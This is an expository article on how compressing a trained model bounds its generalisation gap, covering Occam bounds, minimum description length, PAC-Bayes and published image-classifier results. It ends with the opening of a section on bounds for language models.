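# Model compression and the generalisation gap: bounds from compressed models and the information they retain

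## How a short description limits overfitting

Generalisation is a model's ability to do as well on new data as on its training data. A model that does much worse on new data has overfitted, because it has fitted chance features of its training examples along with the patterns that hold in general. The classical advice is to keep the family of candidate models small, but many neural networks have enough capacity to memorise their whole training set and still often generalise well. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how research has moved from the capacity of a whole family of models to what one trained model retains from its data.

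Counting the bits needed to describe a model is the most concrete way to measure its complexity. Few models have short descriptions, so if one of them fits a large training set, luck is a poor explanation for the fit. This reasoning can be turned into a theorem with a short proof, which gives a bound on the generalisation gap that can be computed on a pocket calculator.

### Risk and the gap

A model is trained on n examples, each an input paired with its correct answer. A loss function scores each prediction from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). For a classifier, the loss is usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A model's empirical risk is its average loss on the training examples, and its population risk is its expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution. The generalisation gap is population risk minus empirical risk. Only empirical risk is observable, so any guarantee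 about population risk requires a bound on the gap.

The gap can be large even for a perfect fit. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a university with 2n students, where the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The learner sees n students and may return any mapping from IDs to "even" and "odd". Some mapping fits every student in the sample, so the empirical risk is zero. But at least half of the students are not in the sample, and the mapping does no better than chance on them, so the expected population risk is at least 1/4. There are 2^(2n) possible mappings, so specifying one takes 2n bits, or two bits for every label in the sample.

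Seldin also states that bounds of this kind assume the examples are independent of one another and future examples come from the same distribution. They therefore don't apply to a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then used on Twitter, however short its description.

### Codes, priors and information

A code assigns a string of bits to every model that training might return. It is prefix-free if no string in it is the beginning of another, so that a reader knows where each string ends without a separator. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code. Write L(h) for the code length of model h, the number of bits in its string. Kraft's inequality limits how many short strings a prefix-free code can hold:

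Σ 2^(−L(h)) ≤ 1, with the sum over all models h in the code.

For the four strings above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so no fifth string can be added. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) gives a three-line proof. If a fair coin is tossed forever and the results are recorded as bits, the record begins with a given string of length L with probability 2^(−L). It cannot begin with two different strings of the code, because one would then be the beginning of the other, which the code does not allow. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities sum to at most 1.

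Conversely, any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality has a matching prefix-free code. Ordinary file formats are often not prefix-free, but they can be made so with a small number of extra bits. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) puts this number at about 2 log₂ L + 1 for a description of L bits, or about 27 for an 8,000-bit file. If the file length is known in advance, no extra bits are needed.

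A prior is a probability distribution over models, fixed before seeing the data. It is another way of expressing code lengths. A code length of L bits corresponds to a prior probability of 2^(−L), and a prior P gives each model h a code length of −log₂ P(h), rounded up to whole bits.

Entropy is the average of −log₂ P over the outcomes of a distribution P, and no prefix-free code can describe those outcomes in fewer bits on average. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because long runs of heads can be described briefly. The KL divergence from Q to P is the average number of extra bits used per outcome when outcomes follow Q but the code is designed for P. For example, encoding the biased coin with one bit per toss, which suits a fair coin, uses 0.53 extra bits per toss.

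Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one random quantity reduces the entropy of another. Between a training set and a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), it measures how much the weights reveal about the examples, and some generalisation bounds are based on it. Yang and colleagues use the fact that, when the weights can take only discrete values, the mutual information is at most the entropy of the weights, which is at most their expected code length. Theorists often measure information in nats, which use natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and converting between the two introduces the factor of ln 2 that often appears in formulas about code length.

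Rate is the number of bits in a description of the weights, per weight or in total. Distortion is the accuracy a model loses when its weights are compressed. Rounding each weight from 32 bits to 4 divides the rate by eight and usually reduces accuracy. The rate–distortion function gives the lowest rate at which any compression method can achieve a given average distortion.

### The bound and its proof

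If a model h is fixed before any data arrive, its losses on the n examples are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, each with expectation equal to the population risk. By Hoeffding's inequality, their average falls short of the population risk by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²).

Seldin gives a full proof of the inequality. The idea is to apply Markov's inequality to the exponential of λ times the total shortfall, for some positive λ. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches k times its mean with probability at most 1/k. Because the examples are independent, the mean of the exponential splits into n factors, each at most exp(λ²/8). The probability that the total shortfall reaches nε is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε), which is smallest when λ = 4ε. Without independence, the mean need not split this way, and the inequality can fail.

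Setting the probability equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap of this one model is at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that is 0.005. The same calculation justifies a held-out test set, where the model is final before it is evaluated on the examples.

The argument fails for a trained model, because training uses the sample to pick the model and so favours models that happen to do better on the sample than they would on new data. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by asking each candidate for one shot. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. A guarantee proved for every candidate model at once avoids this problem, because it holds for whichever one training returns.

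Each extra candidate brings its own chance of failure, and by the union bound the chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the individual chances. Think of δ as a budget for failure. With M candidates, an equal split gives each of them δ/M, and ln(M/δ) takes the place of ln(1/δ) in the bound. With infinitely many candidates an equal split leaves nothing for anyone. An unequal split still works: give model h the share δ · 2^(−L(h)), so that models with short codes get most of the budget. Since

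ln(1/(δ · 2^(−L(h)))) = L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ),

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap of h by √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)), except with probability δ · 2^(−L(h)). By Kraft's inequality these shares sum to at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every model h in the code satisfies

population risk of h − empirical risk of h ≤ √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

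Seldin proves this result, called the Occam's razor bound, for any set of weights that sum to at most 1. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states the bound in the code-length form above.

Apart from the small ln(1/δ) term, the bound depends only on L/n, the number of bits in the model's description per training example. The training algorithm, the architecture and the number of parameters do not appear in the formula. Halving the guaranteed gap requires four times the data or a description a quarter as long.

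### What it gives for 60,000 examples

For a model that fits in 1,000 bytes, with n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, L is 8,000 bits and L ln 2 is about 5,545. Adding ln 20, about 3, gives 5,548. Dividing by 120,000 gives 0.0462, and the square root is 0.215. The table has the same calculation for other sizes, with a last column for models that make no training errors.

| Description | Code length (bits) | Gap at most | Population risk at most, if empirical risk is zero |
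|---|---|---|---|
| One model, fixed in advance | 0 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 40 bytes | 320 | 0.043 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 bytes | 8,000 | 0.215 | 0.092 |
| 100,000 raw 32-bit weights | 3,200,000 | 4.3 | 37 |

A 1,000-byte classifier that gets 3% of its training examples wrong will therefore get at most 24.5% of new ones wrong, with 95% confidence. This bound is loose but still useful on a task with ten equally common classes, where guessing is wrong 90% of the time. The 40-byte model has a much tighter guarantee, but it is hard to find a model that small that fits the training data well.

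The bound in the last row is vacuous, meaning that it is no better than what random guessing or the range of the loss already guarantees. The bound is 4.3, but a loss between 0 and 1 can never produce a gap larger than 1. The network may still generalise well, but this description of it is too long to give a useful guarantee. For the bound to drop below 1, the whole description has to fit in about 173,000 bits, or 1.7 bits for each of the 100,000 weights. To match the 1,000-byte model, it has to average 0.08 bits per weight.

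Requiring more confidence, by contrast, barely loosens the bound. Lowering δ from one in twenty to one in a million moves the 1,000-byte figure from 0.2150 to 0.2152. The birthday example is also consistent with the bound, because a code length of 2n bits gives a limit of about √(ln 2), or 0.83, well above the learner's unavoidable gap of 1/4.

A model with no training errors allows a sharper argument, which *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) sets out in the same weighted form. Suppose h has population risk above ε, with a loss of 1 for each wrong answer. It gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all n of them with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most exp(−εn). Give h its usual share of the budget, δ · 2^(−L(h)), and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model with zero empirical risk satisfies

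population risk of h ≤ (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

The bound no longer contains a square root. For the 1,000-byte model the limit is 5,548/60,000, or about 0.09, less than half of what Hoeffding's inequality gives. Hoeffding's inequality gives a larger limit because it allows for losses that fluctuate as much as fair coin tosses, while the losses of a model that rarely errs fluctuate much less. The kl inequality, which Seldin also proves, applies to models with a few training errors and gives a limit between these two.

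### Occam algorithms and minimum description length

Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved the zero-error version in *Occam's razor* (1987). They showed that a polynomial-time method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the observations yields a learning algorithm in Leslie Valiant's sense, which reaches any chosen accuracy with any chosen confidence from a manageable number of examples. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) restates the theorem as a sample size. If a hypothesis of L bits fits every example, (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough to guarantee an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. For instance, a hypothesis of 8,000 bits needs to fit about 111,000 examples perfectly to guarantee at most 5% error with 95% confidence.

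To count as short, a description must grow more slowly than the training set. Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani, in their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, note that a learner can always store the training set in a table and give an arbitrary answer for everything else. The table is consistent with the data, but nobody would expect it to predict labels for new examples. Its length grows in proportion to the number of examples, n. Their definition of an Occam algorithm excludes the table by letting the hypothesis grow only as n^β, for some constant β below 1 (times a factor that depends on the problem), so for large n the hypothesis encodes n labels in far fewer than n bits. As β approaches 1, the number of examples that the theorem requires goes to infinity. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023) follows earlier work by Board and Pitt in the opposite direction, constructing an Occam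 algorithm from a polynomial-time learner.

Minimum description length, a principle that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, treats learning as data compression. Yang and colleagues explain its two-part code as a message from Alice to Bob, who has the inputs of the training set and wants the labels. Alice first sends a model, which takes L bits. She then sends the labels in a code built from the model's predictions, which takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the model gives to the true labels. She picks the model that minimises the total, so she uses a longer model only if it shortens the label code by more bits than it adds. This rule selects a model but does not by itself guarantee anything about new data, whereas the code-length bound does. Suppose that some model f in the code produced the labels and that the learner returns the shortest model that fits them all. The learner's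 model is then no longer than f, and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* concludes that the population risk of the learner's model is at most (L(f) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, a guarantee that depends on the complexity of the true model f.

A model can also be described by a few training examples that determine it, an approach called sample compression that Littlestone and Warmuth (1986) introduced in *Relating Data Compression and Learnability*. Floyd and Warmuth's example is a target rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The scheme keeps only the top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost positive examples, and the smallest rectangle around those four labels every discarded example correctly. The proof that such a model generalises uses the discarded examples as a test set and takes a union bound over the possible choices of what to keep, so the rectangle itself never needs to be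 encoded in bits. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats fixed binary codes as the special case that keeps no examples and puts everything in extra bits. Keeping examples can describe more models, because strings of bounded length can name only finitely many, while a bounded number of examples can pick a threshold out of infinitely many on the real line. The paper proves that every class of classifiers with VC dimension d (the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way) has a scheme with O(d² log² d) examples and O(d log² d) extra bits. The best earlier general bound was exponential in d. A team of AI agents running on Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof. Floyd and Warmuth's conjecture that O(d) examples suffice is still open. For schemes that must return a member of the original class, *Proper sample compression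 schemes for VC classes* (Chernikov, 2026) gives a bound exponential in d.

### Why the code has to come before the data

Suppose a learner trains a model first and then designs the code. The learner can assign the trained model the string 0 and begin every other string with 1. The code is prefix-free and the model's code length is 1 bit, so with 60,000 examples the formula gives a gap of at most 0.0055. The learner could do the same for the memorised birthdays, where the true gap is at least 0.25 on average, so the bound does not hold. The proof fails where it applies Hoeffding's inequality, which needs a failure probability that does not depend on the sample. Here the learner used the sample to choose which model got a large share of the total failure probability.

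Seldin stresses that the weights can be arbitrary as long as they do not depend on the sample, so a code that suits the problem badly loosens the bound but leaves it valid. A code may also draw on anything independent of the training sample, such as an older data set. A practitioner can choose among several codes after training if the description also identifies the chosen code, which adds 4 bits when there are sixteen to choose from. The same accounting applies to the architecture, the rounding scheme and any other decision that the decoder needs and that the training data influenced.

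The code is arbitrary, and Cosma Shalizi argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) that the theorem has little to do with simplicity. He numbers all classification rules in some order and allows only those whose number is m^(m^m) for a prime m no larger than n. Most of these rules are enormous programs, but there are only about n/ln n of them, so if one fits all the data, a union bound shows that it will very probably keep working on new data. Although "rule number m^(m^m)" is itself a short description, a list of 5,000 rules drawn at random would serve equally well, provided the draw came before the data. Its position on the list would then identify each rule in 13 bits. Shalizi is right that the proof works because there are few rules. Simplicity enters only through the choice of code, because people choose codes that give short strings to regular, repetitive or sparse models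 in the hope that training will produce one of those.

### Many parameters, few bits

A file of raw weights is usually a longer description of a network than necessary. For example, a network might have 100,000 weights, of which only 20 are non-zero. A code designed in advance for networks of this architecture with exactly 20 non-zero weights can give the position of each in 17 bits. If 8 bits are enough for its value, the whole network takes 500 bits. With 60,000 examples, the gap is then at most 0.054, whereas the raw file, which describes the same function, gives a bound of 4.3. Real networks are rarely this sparse, and shortening their descriptions takes methods such as quantisation, which rounds weights to a small set of values.

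At its shortest, the code length is the model's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* uses the self-delimiting version of this quantity in the bound and notes that the result can be non-trivial even for models with many more parameters than training examples. No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general, but the bound holds for any description of the model, including a compressed file whose decompressor was chosen beforehand. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) observes that only the model's size matters for this purpose, so the compression method does not need to reduce running time.

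Whether a network has a short description depends heavily on its training data. If the 60,000 training labels are coin flips, there are 2^60,000 equally likely ways for them to fall. A prefix-free code has at most 2^8,000 strings of 8,000 bits (1,000 bytes) or fewer, so the chance that any model described by such a string fits all the labels is at most 2^(−52,000). A large enough network can still memorise the labels, but, except in that extremely unlikely case, no compression method can reduce it to 1,000 bytes and still fit them all.

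## Compressing an image classifier and counting its bits

A computed bound is only as tight as the shortest description anyone has found of the model. Most of this work has been on image classifiers. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 small training photographs, in ten and a hundred classes, and ImageNet has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A bound on the error rate is vacuous if it is no lower than the error rate of random guessing, which is 90% with ten classes, 99% with a hundred and 99.9% with a thousand.

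### From trained network to code length

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) describes a complete procedure for compressing an image classifier and counting its bits. Its smallest compressed network is a version of LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, trained on MNIST.

The sender and receiver of the description agree on the architecture, a random seed, the file format and a list of possible settings before seeing the training images, so none of these adds to the code length.

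The next step is to leave few numbers to describe. One way is pruning, which sets most weights to zero. The description then has to include the positions of the surviving weights. If 1.5% of them survive in no particular pattern, each position takes about 7.5 bits, which is often more than the value stored there. Lotfi and colleagues train in a random subspace instead. They write the network's D weights as

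θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is the random initialisation, P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns, and training adjusts only the d numbers in w. The receiver can regenerate θ₀ and P from the seed, so the sender transmits only w. The price is accuracy, since training can now reach only a thin slice of the possible networks. For MNIST, d is 1,000.

Quantisation then rounds each number in w to one of seven levels. Training continues for 30 epochs (passes through the data) with rounding on, adjusting both the levels and the weights. Rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, which would stop gradient descent, so the gradient calculation treats the rounding step as if it were absent.

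A fixed-length code would use 3 bits for each of the seven-level weights. Arithmetic coding encodes the whole string at once and needs only about the entropy of the levels per weight, which is at most log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, and less when some levels are more common than others. The receiver also needs the levels themselves, their frequencies and the chosen settings. Finally come the roughly 2 log₂ L bits that mark the end of the file. The total for the MNIST network is then at most:

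| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| 1,000 rounded weights, up to 2.81 bits each | 2,808 |
| Overhead of arithmetic coding | 2 |
| Seven levels, 16 bits each | 112 |
| Frequencies of the levels, 10 bits each | 70 |
| Settings, one of 720 combinations | 10 |
| Marking the end of the file | 24 |
| Total | 3,026 |

This is close to the 0.38 KB that Lotfi and colleagues report (at 8,192 bits per KB). Nearly all of the bits encode the weights. The settings are the learning rate, the subspace dimension, the number of levels and the starting point for the levels.

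The last step is to put the total into a bound. For 3,026 bits and 60,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality would allow a gap of 13 percentage points. Lotfi and colleagues use an inequality due to Olivier Catoni, which, like the kl inequality, is tighter for accurate models. It bounds the population risk (training error plus gap) at 11.6%. This implies that the compressed network gets about 4% of its training images wrong, leaving less than 8 points for the gap.

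### Noise stability and random projection

An earlier approach tried to prove that trained networks have to be compressible. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, start from the simplest possible code. If a compressed network g has q parameters and each takes one of r values, there are r^q possible networks, and q log₂ r bits identify any one of them. Suppose that on every training input, each class score from g is within γ of the score from the original network f. Then, with high probability over the n training examples,

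population risk of g ≤ margin loss of f + O(√(q log r / n)).

The margin loss is the share of training examples on which f does not score the correct class more than γ above every other class. It replaces the empirical risk because a small change in the scores cannot alter a prediction with a wide margin. The theorem is a special case of the code-length bound with a fixed-length code, so the main difficulty is showing that q can be small.

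Arora and colleagues get this from noise stability. They took a trained VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, and added random noise to the input of one layer, with a norm equal to 10% of the input's. The relative error shrank quickly as it passed through the higher layers. For a single layer with weight matrix A and input x, the relevant quantity is the noise sensitivity, the expected squared size of the noise at the output divided by that of the signal. With Gaussian noise scaled to the norm of x, it equals

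‖A‖_F² ‖x‖² / ‖Ax‖²,

where ‖A‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of A. Noise spreads over all directions, while the inputs of a trained layer tend to line up with the directions that the layer amplifies. The layer cushion μ expresses the same thing the other way up, so that 1/μ² is the sensitivity at the worst training input. An interlayer cushion does this for several layers together, treating them as approximately linear.

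If the upper layers damp noise, a compression method can afford to introduce errors, provided that they resemble noise. Random projection has this property. Before seeing the data, draw k random matrices M₁, …, M_k of the same shape as A, with entries of +1 and −1. Multiply A entry by entry with each of them and add up the products, which gives k numbers ⟨A, M_j⟩. Keep only those numbers, and rebuild the layer as

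Â = (1/k) Σ ⟨A, M_j⟩ M_j.

Â equals A on average, because the entries of M_j are independent and have mean zero, so the cross terms cancel. For any fixed vectors u and v, the error in uᵀÂv is at most ε‖A‖_F‖u‖‖v‖, except with probability η, once k reaches ln(1/η)/ε². The number of values to keep therefore depends on the error that the upper layers tolerate, not on the size of the matrix. The random matrices contain far more bits than A does, but these bits are not counted, for the same reason as those of the matrix P above. Arora and colleagues call the random matrices a helper string. It can also include the random initialisation, so that only the change made by training has to be compressed.

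Convolutional layers need an extra step because they apply the same filter across the whole image. Compressing the filter once would repeat the same error at every location, so the errors would not behave like independent noise. Compressing it separately at each location would multiply the number of parameters. Arora and colleagues instead generate compressed copies of the filter such that any small group of them is independent, which increases the parameter count by only a logarithmic factor.

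The resulting bound for VGG-19 is still vacuous. The network fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and classifies 92.45% of validation images correctly. For the layers from the ninth up, the effective number of parameters is between 1% and 3% of the actual number, but for the sixth layer it is 3.5 million, nearly six times the layer's actual number of weights. The seven layers that the paper lists have about 4.2 million effective parameters in total. Even at one bit each, the code-length bound would allow a gap of more than 5. These counts also leave out constants, logarithms and the dependence on depth. In the version for fully connected networks, the omitted factors include 72 times the square of the depth, or about 26,000 for 19 layers.

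Arora and colleagues' bound is a real improvement on the earlier ones they compare it with, which multiply the norms of the layers together and are all about 10^15 or larger. Larger cushions give a smaller bound, and an AlexNet trained on real CIFAR-10 labels, with 77% validation accuracy, had larger cushions than one trained on shuffled labels, with 10%. But the theorem applies only to the compressed network g, and it doesn't give a usable number even for g.

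### Adding noise instead of rounding

Rounding removes precision that a network doesn't need. PAC-Bayes bounds achieve something similar with random noise. In place of one model, they certify a distribution Q over models, called the posterior, from which the classifier draws fresh weights for each prediction. For any prior P, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

kl(empirical risk of Q ‖ population risk of Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1),

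where kl(a‖b) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b, and the risks are averages over Q. If Q is a single model with prior probability 2^(−L), then KL(Q‖P) is L ln 2, the familiar code-length term.

A spread-out Q takes fewer bits to send than a single model, by the "bits-back" argument. Sending one draw from Q takes, on average, the cross-entropy of Q and P in bits. But any draw would do, so the sender can let a second, unrelated message determine which one to send. The receiver, who also knows Q, can recover that message from the choice. The message carries as many bits as the entropy of Q, and subtracting them leaves exactly KL(Q‖P). For example, a single weight with a Gaussian prior takes no bits if it can vary with the prior's standard deviation and its mean hasn't moved. If it has to be accurate to a hundredth of that standard deviation, it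 takes 5.9 bits. Moving its mean by one prior standard deviation adds 0.7 bits.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. They chose an easy task, telling the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 on 55,000 MNIST images. They first trained a fully connected network in the usual way. Then they used gradient descent on the bound itself to adjust the mean of each weight and the width of its noise, so that weights with little effect on the loss became very noisy. They centred the prior on the random initialisation, because training moves most weights only a short distance from it. They chose the width of the prior afterwards from a fixed grid, which added a small union-bound term.

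For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units and 471,000 parameters, the KL term was 5,144 nats. That is about 7,400 bits, or one bit for every 63 parameters. This is comparable to the size of the 1,000-byte model in the earlier table, but it did not require designing a file format. The noisy network, which is the only one the guarantee covers, was wrong on 2.8% of training images and 3.4% of test images, and the bound on its error was 16.1%. The bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3% across six architectures, the largest of which had 2.4 million parameters. With random labels, the KL term rose to 201,131 nats and the bound was vacuous.

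### Pruning to ImageNet, and the random subspace

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, combined compression with a bits-back correction for noise. They pruned a LeNet-5 with 431,000 weights until 1.5% were left, rounded the remaining weights to 4 bits each, and stored the result in 8.1 KB. Adding noise to each remaining weight barely changed the accuracy, and the bits-back correction for this tolerance was 1.88 KB. Subtracting this left 6.23 KB, which gave a bound of 46% on MNIST. They used a fixed 72 bits to encode the file's length, which is far more than 2 log₂ L but negligible for a file this size.

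On ImageNet they started with an off-the-shelf compressed network, SqueezeNet, whose 0.47 MB file gives an error bound of 98.6%. To improve on this, they pruned and quantised a small MobileNet from 5.93 MB to 452 KB, or 350 KB after the correction for noise. The bound on its error was 96.5%, the first non-vacuous one for ImageNet. The noisy network misclassified 35% of training images, and Hoeffding's inequality would have added about 90 points to that, making the bound vacuous. They used Catoni's inequality instead, which is much tighter when a description uses several bits per training example.

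The pruned MobileNet misclassified about 40% of validation images, so the bound is far above its measured error. Zhou and colleagues estimated that the bound would be close to the test error, at about 33%, for a network with 10% training error and 30% test error compressed to 30 KB.

Lotfi and colleagues replaced pruning with a random subspace. To isolate the effect of this change, they also ran their pipeline with pruning instead of the subspace and kept everything else the same.

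| Data set | Pruning: size | Pruning: bound | Subspace: size | Subspace: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.5 KB | 47.9% | 0.4 KB | 11.6% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 3.5 KB | 54.9% | 0.8 KB | 32.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.3 KB | 74.4% | 1.3 KB | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.8 KB | 100% | 1.2 KB | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.7 KB | 99.9% | 4.1 KB | 94.6% |

On ImageNet they compressed a MobileViT to 46.3 KB and improved the bound to 93.5% (94.1% in one passage of the paper).

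The table does not show how poorly these small networks fit their training data. As with MNIST, the size and the bound together imply the training error, which is roughly a third for the CIFAR-10 network and about 70% for the ImageNet one. A larger subspace would fit the images better, but the extra bits would outweigh the gain, so the search selects a poor classifier with a very short description. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, criticise the method for this. They argue that a bound that relies on a large training error for a network that could reach almost zero measures the quality of the compression scheme more than it explains why the original network generalises. They also found that the KL term stays almost constant as the training set grows, and so does not reflect how the difficulty of learning changes with the amount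 of data.

The first of these points is stronger. We would expect a flat code length if a task takes a fixed number of bits to learn, and the bound still tightens as those bits are spread over more examples. But a bound for a classifier that mislabels a third of its training images gives little information about one that mislabels none.

The description length depends on structure in the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, every subspace dimension gave a bound of 100%, because small subspaces could not fit the labels and large ones took more bits to describe than the labels themselves. Shuffling the pixels of each image left a fully connected network as compressible as before but removed the advantage of a convolutional network, which depends on neighbouring pixels being related. Networks with built-in rotational symmetry compressed better than ordinary ones on rotated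 digits and no better on upright ones. Training on all the data at once gave almost the same MNIST bound as training on small random batches (11.2% against 11.6%), so a short description does not require the randomness of ordinary training.

Zhou and colleagues saw a weaker form of the label effect with pruning. A 56-layer network trained on completely random CIFAR-10 labels kept almost all its training accuracy after losing half its weights, just like one trained on real labels, so being able to discard half the weights is not evidence of generalisation. Networks trained with a larger share of random labels lost accuracy faster only when they were pruned further.

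When Lotfi and colleagues widened their CIFAR-10 network, its compressed size grew, though slowly, so the bound got worse, even though wider networks usually generalise better in practice. The tightest bound came from a network with only slightly more parameters than training images. Lotfi and colleagues suspect that a better compression scheme would reverse this trend.

### What the prior already contains

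A prior can depend on any data not used to compute the bound, so Lotfi and colleagues also replaced the random initialisation θ₀ with weights pretrained on another dataset. The code then describes only the change made by fine-tuning. They also used part of the training set for this purpose, training a network on half or more of the examples, centring the prior on it, and computing the bound from the remaining examples only.

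| Data set | Random initialisation | Pretrained on other data | Pretrained on part of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 9.0% (SVHN) | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 32.8% | 28.2% (CIFAR-10) | 10.1% |
| SVHN | 36.1% | 29.1% (ImageNet) | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 35.1% (ImageNet) | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 81.3% (ImageNet) | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | – | 40.9% |

All of these bounds are valid, but what their bits cover depends on the initialisation. With a random initialisation, the bits cover everything that the network learned from the images. With ImageNet pretraining, the 1.0 KB for CIFAR-10 covers only what fine-tuning added to a network that could already recognise photographs. The bound does not count the many megabytes of pretrained weights or explain why the pretraining worked. It does show that transfer from ImageNet reduces the number of bits needed to describe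 a good CIFAR-10 classifier.

The results in the last column are even less informative about learning. The best bounds there all came from a subspace of dimension zero, so the network was not fine-tuned. It had learned everything from the first part of the data, and the second part was used only to test it. As Lotfi and colleagues point out, the PAC-Bayes bound then reduces to Hoeffding's inequality on a validation set. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) compares PAC-Bayes bounds that other researchers had published using priors of this kind with simple test bounds. For a 15-layer CIFAR-10 network with 70% of the data used for the prior, the PAC-Bayes bound is 16.7%. Testing the network at the centre of the prior on the other 30% gives a bound of 15.6%, with no posterior and no KL term. The test bound was also tighter on most of the other data sets.

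### The tightest guarantees in 2026

By the end of 2026 the bounds are much tighter, but the methods that produce them don't count bits. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the training set into five parts and, for each part, train an extra network on the other four. They classify the omitted images by looking up the nearest training images in the extra network's last hidden layer. Their bound on the final network's error is the sum of bounds on three rates: how often this lookup is wrong, how often it disagrees with the extra network, and how often the extra network disagrees with the final one on further, unlabelled images. The bound applies to the final network without added noise or compression. For networks trained from scratch, it is 2.6% on MNIST, 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100, against test errors of 0.6%, 4.3% and 19.4%.

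Göring and colleagues get 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 23.1% on ImageNet with a nearest-neighbour classifier built on frozen features from DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on other images. Again, these figures do not account for anything learned in pretraining.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, divide the input space into regions and count the training images in each. They report non-vacuous bounds for 30 unmodified ImageNet networks with up to 600 million parameters. For a vision transformer with a validation error of 20%, the bound is 30%. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, bound the error of an unmodified network using a simpler surrogate that mostly agrees with it. Göring and colleagues cite this method's CIFAR-10 bound as 17.4%. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025),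 in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, build a sharper PAC-Bayes bound into the training objective. Lotfi and colleagues had reported a CIFAR-10 bound of 58.2% three years earlier, although García-Pérez and colleagues describe their own CIFAR-10 bounds as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks.

Göring and colleagues still use the 2022 results of Lotfi and colleagues as the comparison for bounds that count every bit learned from the training images. If only a numerical bound is needed, it is easier to test the network on labelled images not used in training. A network that misclassifies 4.3% of 10,000 such images has a true error rate of at most about 4.8%, with 95% confidence.

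## Computing a bound for a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Researchers usually score language models by log loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually followed. Guessing uniformly over GPT-2's vocabulary gives a log loss of log₂ 50,257, or 15.6 bits per token (10.8 nats), so a bound at or above that level is vacuous.

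Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to this loss. It requires independent examples, but the tokens in a document depend on one another. An article that mentions a hurricane once will probably mention it again, so a thousand tokens from that article provide less information about language in general than a thousand tokens from separate articles. The inequality also requires a loss with a limited range, and log loss has no upper limit. If a model gives a token a probability of 10^(−30) and the token then appears, the loss is about 100 bits.

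### Mixing in a uniform guess

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, limit the loss by prediction smoothing. They mix the model's prediction p with a uniform distribution over the V tokens of the vocabulary:

p_s = (1 − α)p + α/V.

Every token now has a probability of at least α/V, so its loss is at most log₂(V/α) bits. The smallest possible loss is slightly above zero, because p_s can never reach 1. All losses therefore lie in an interval of width

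Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α).

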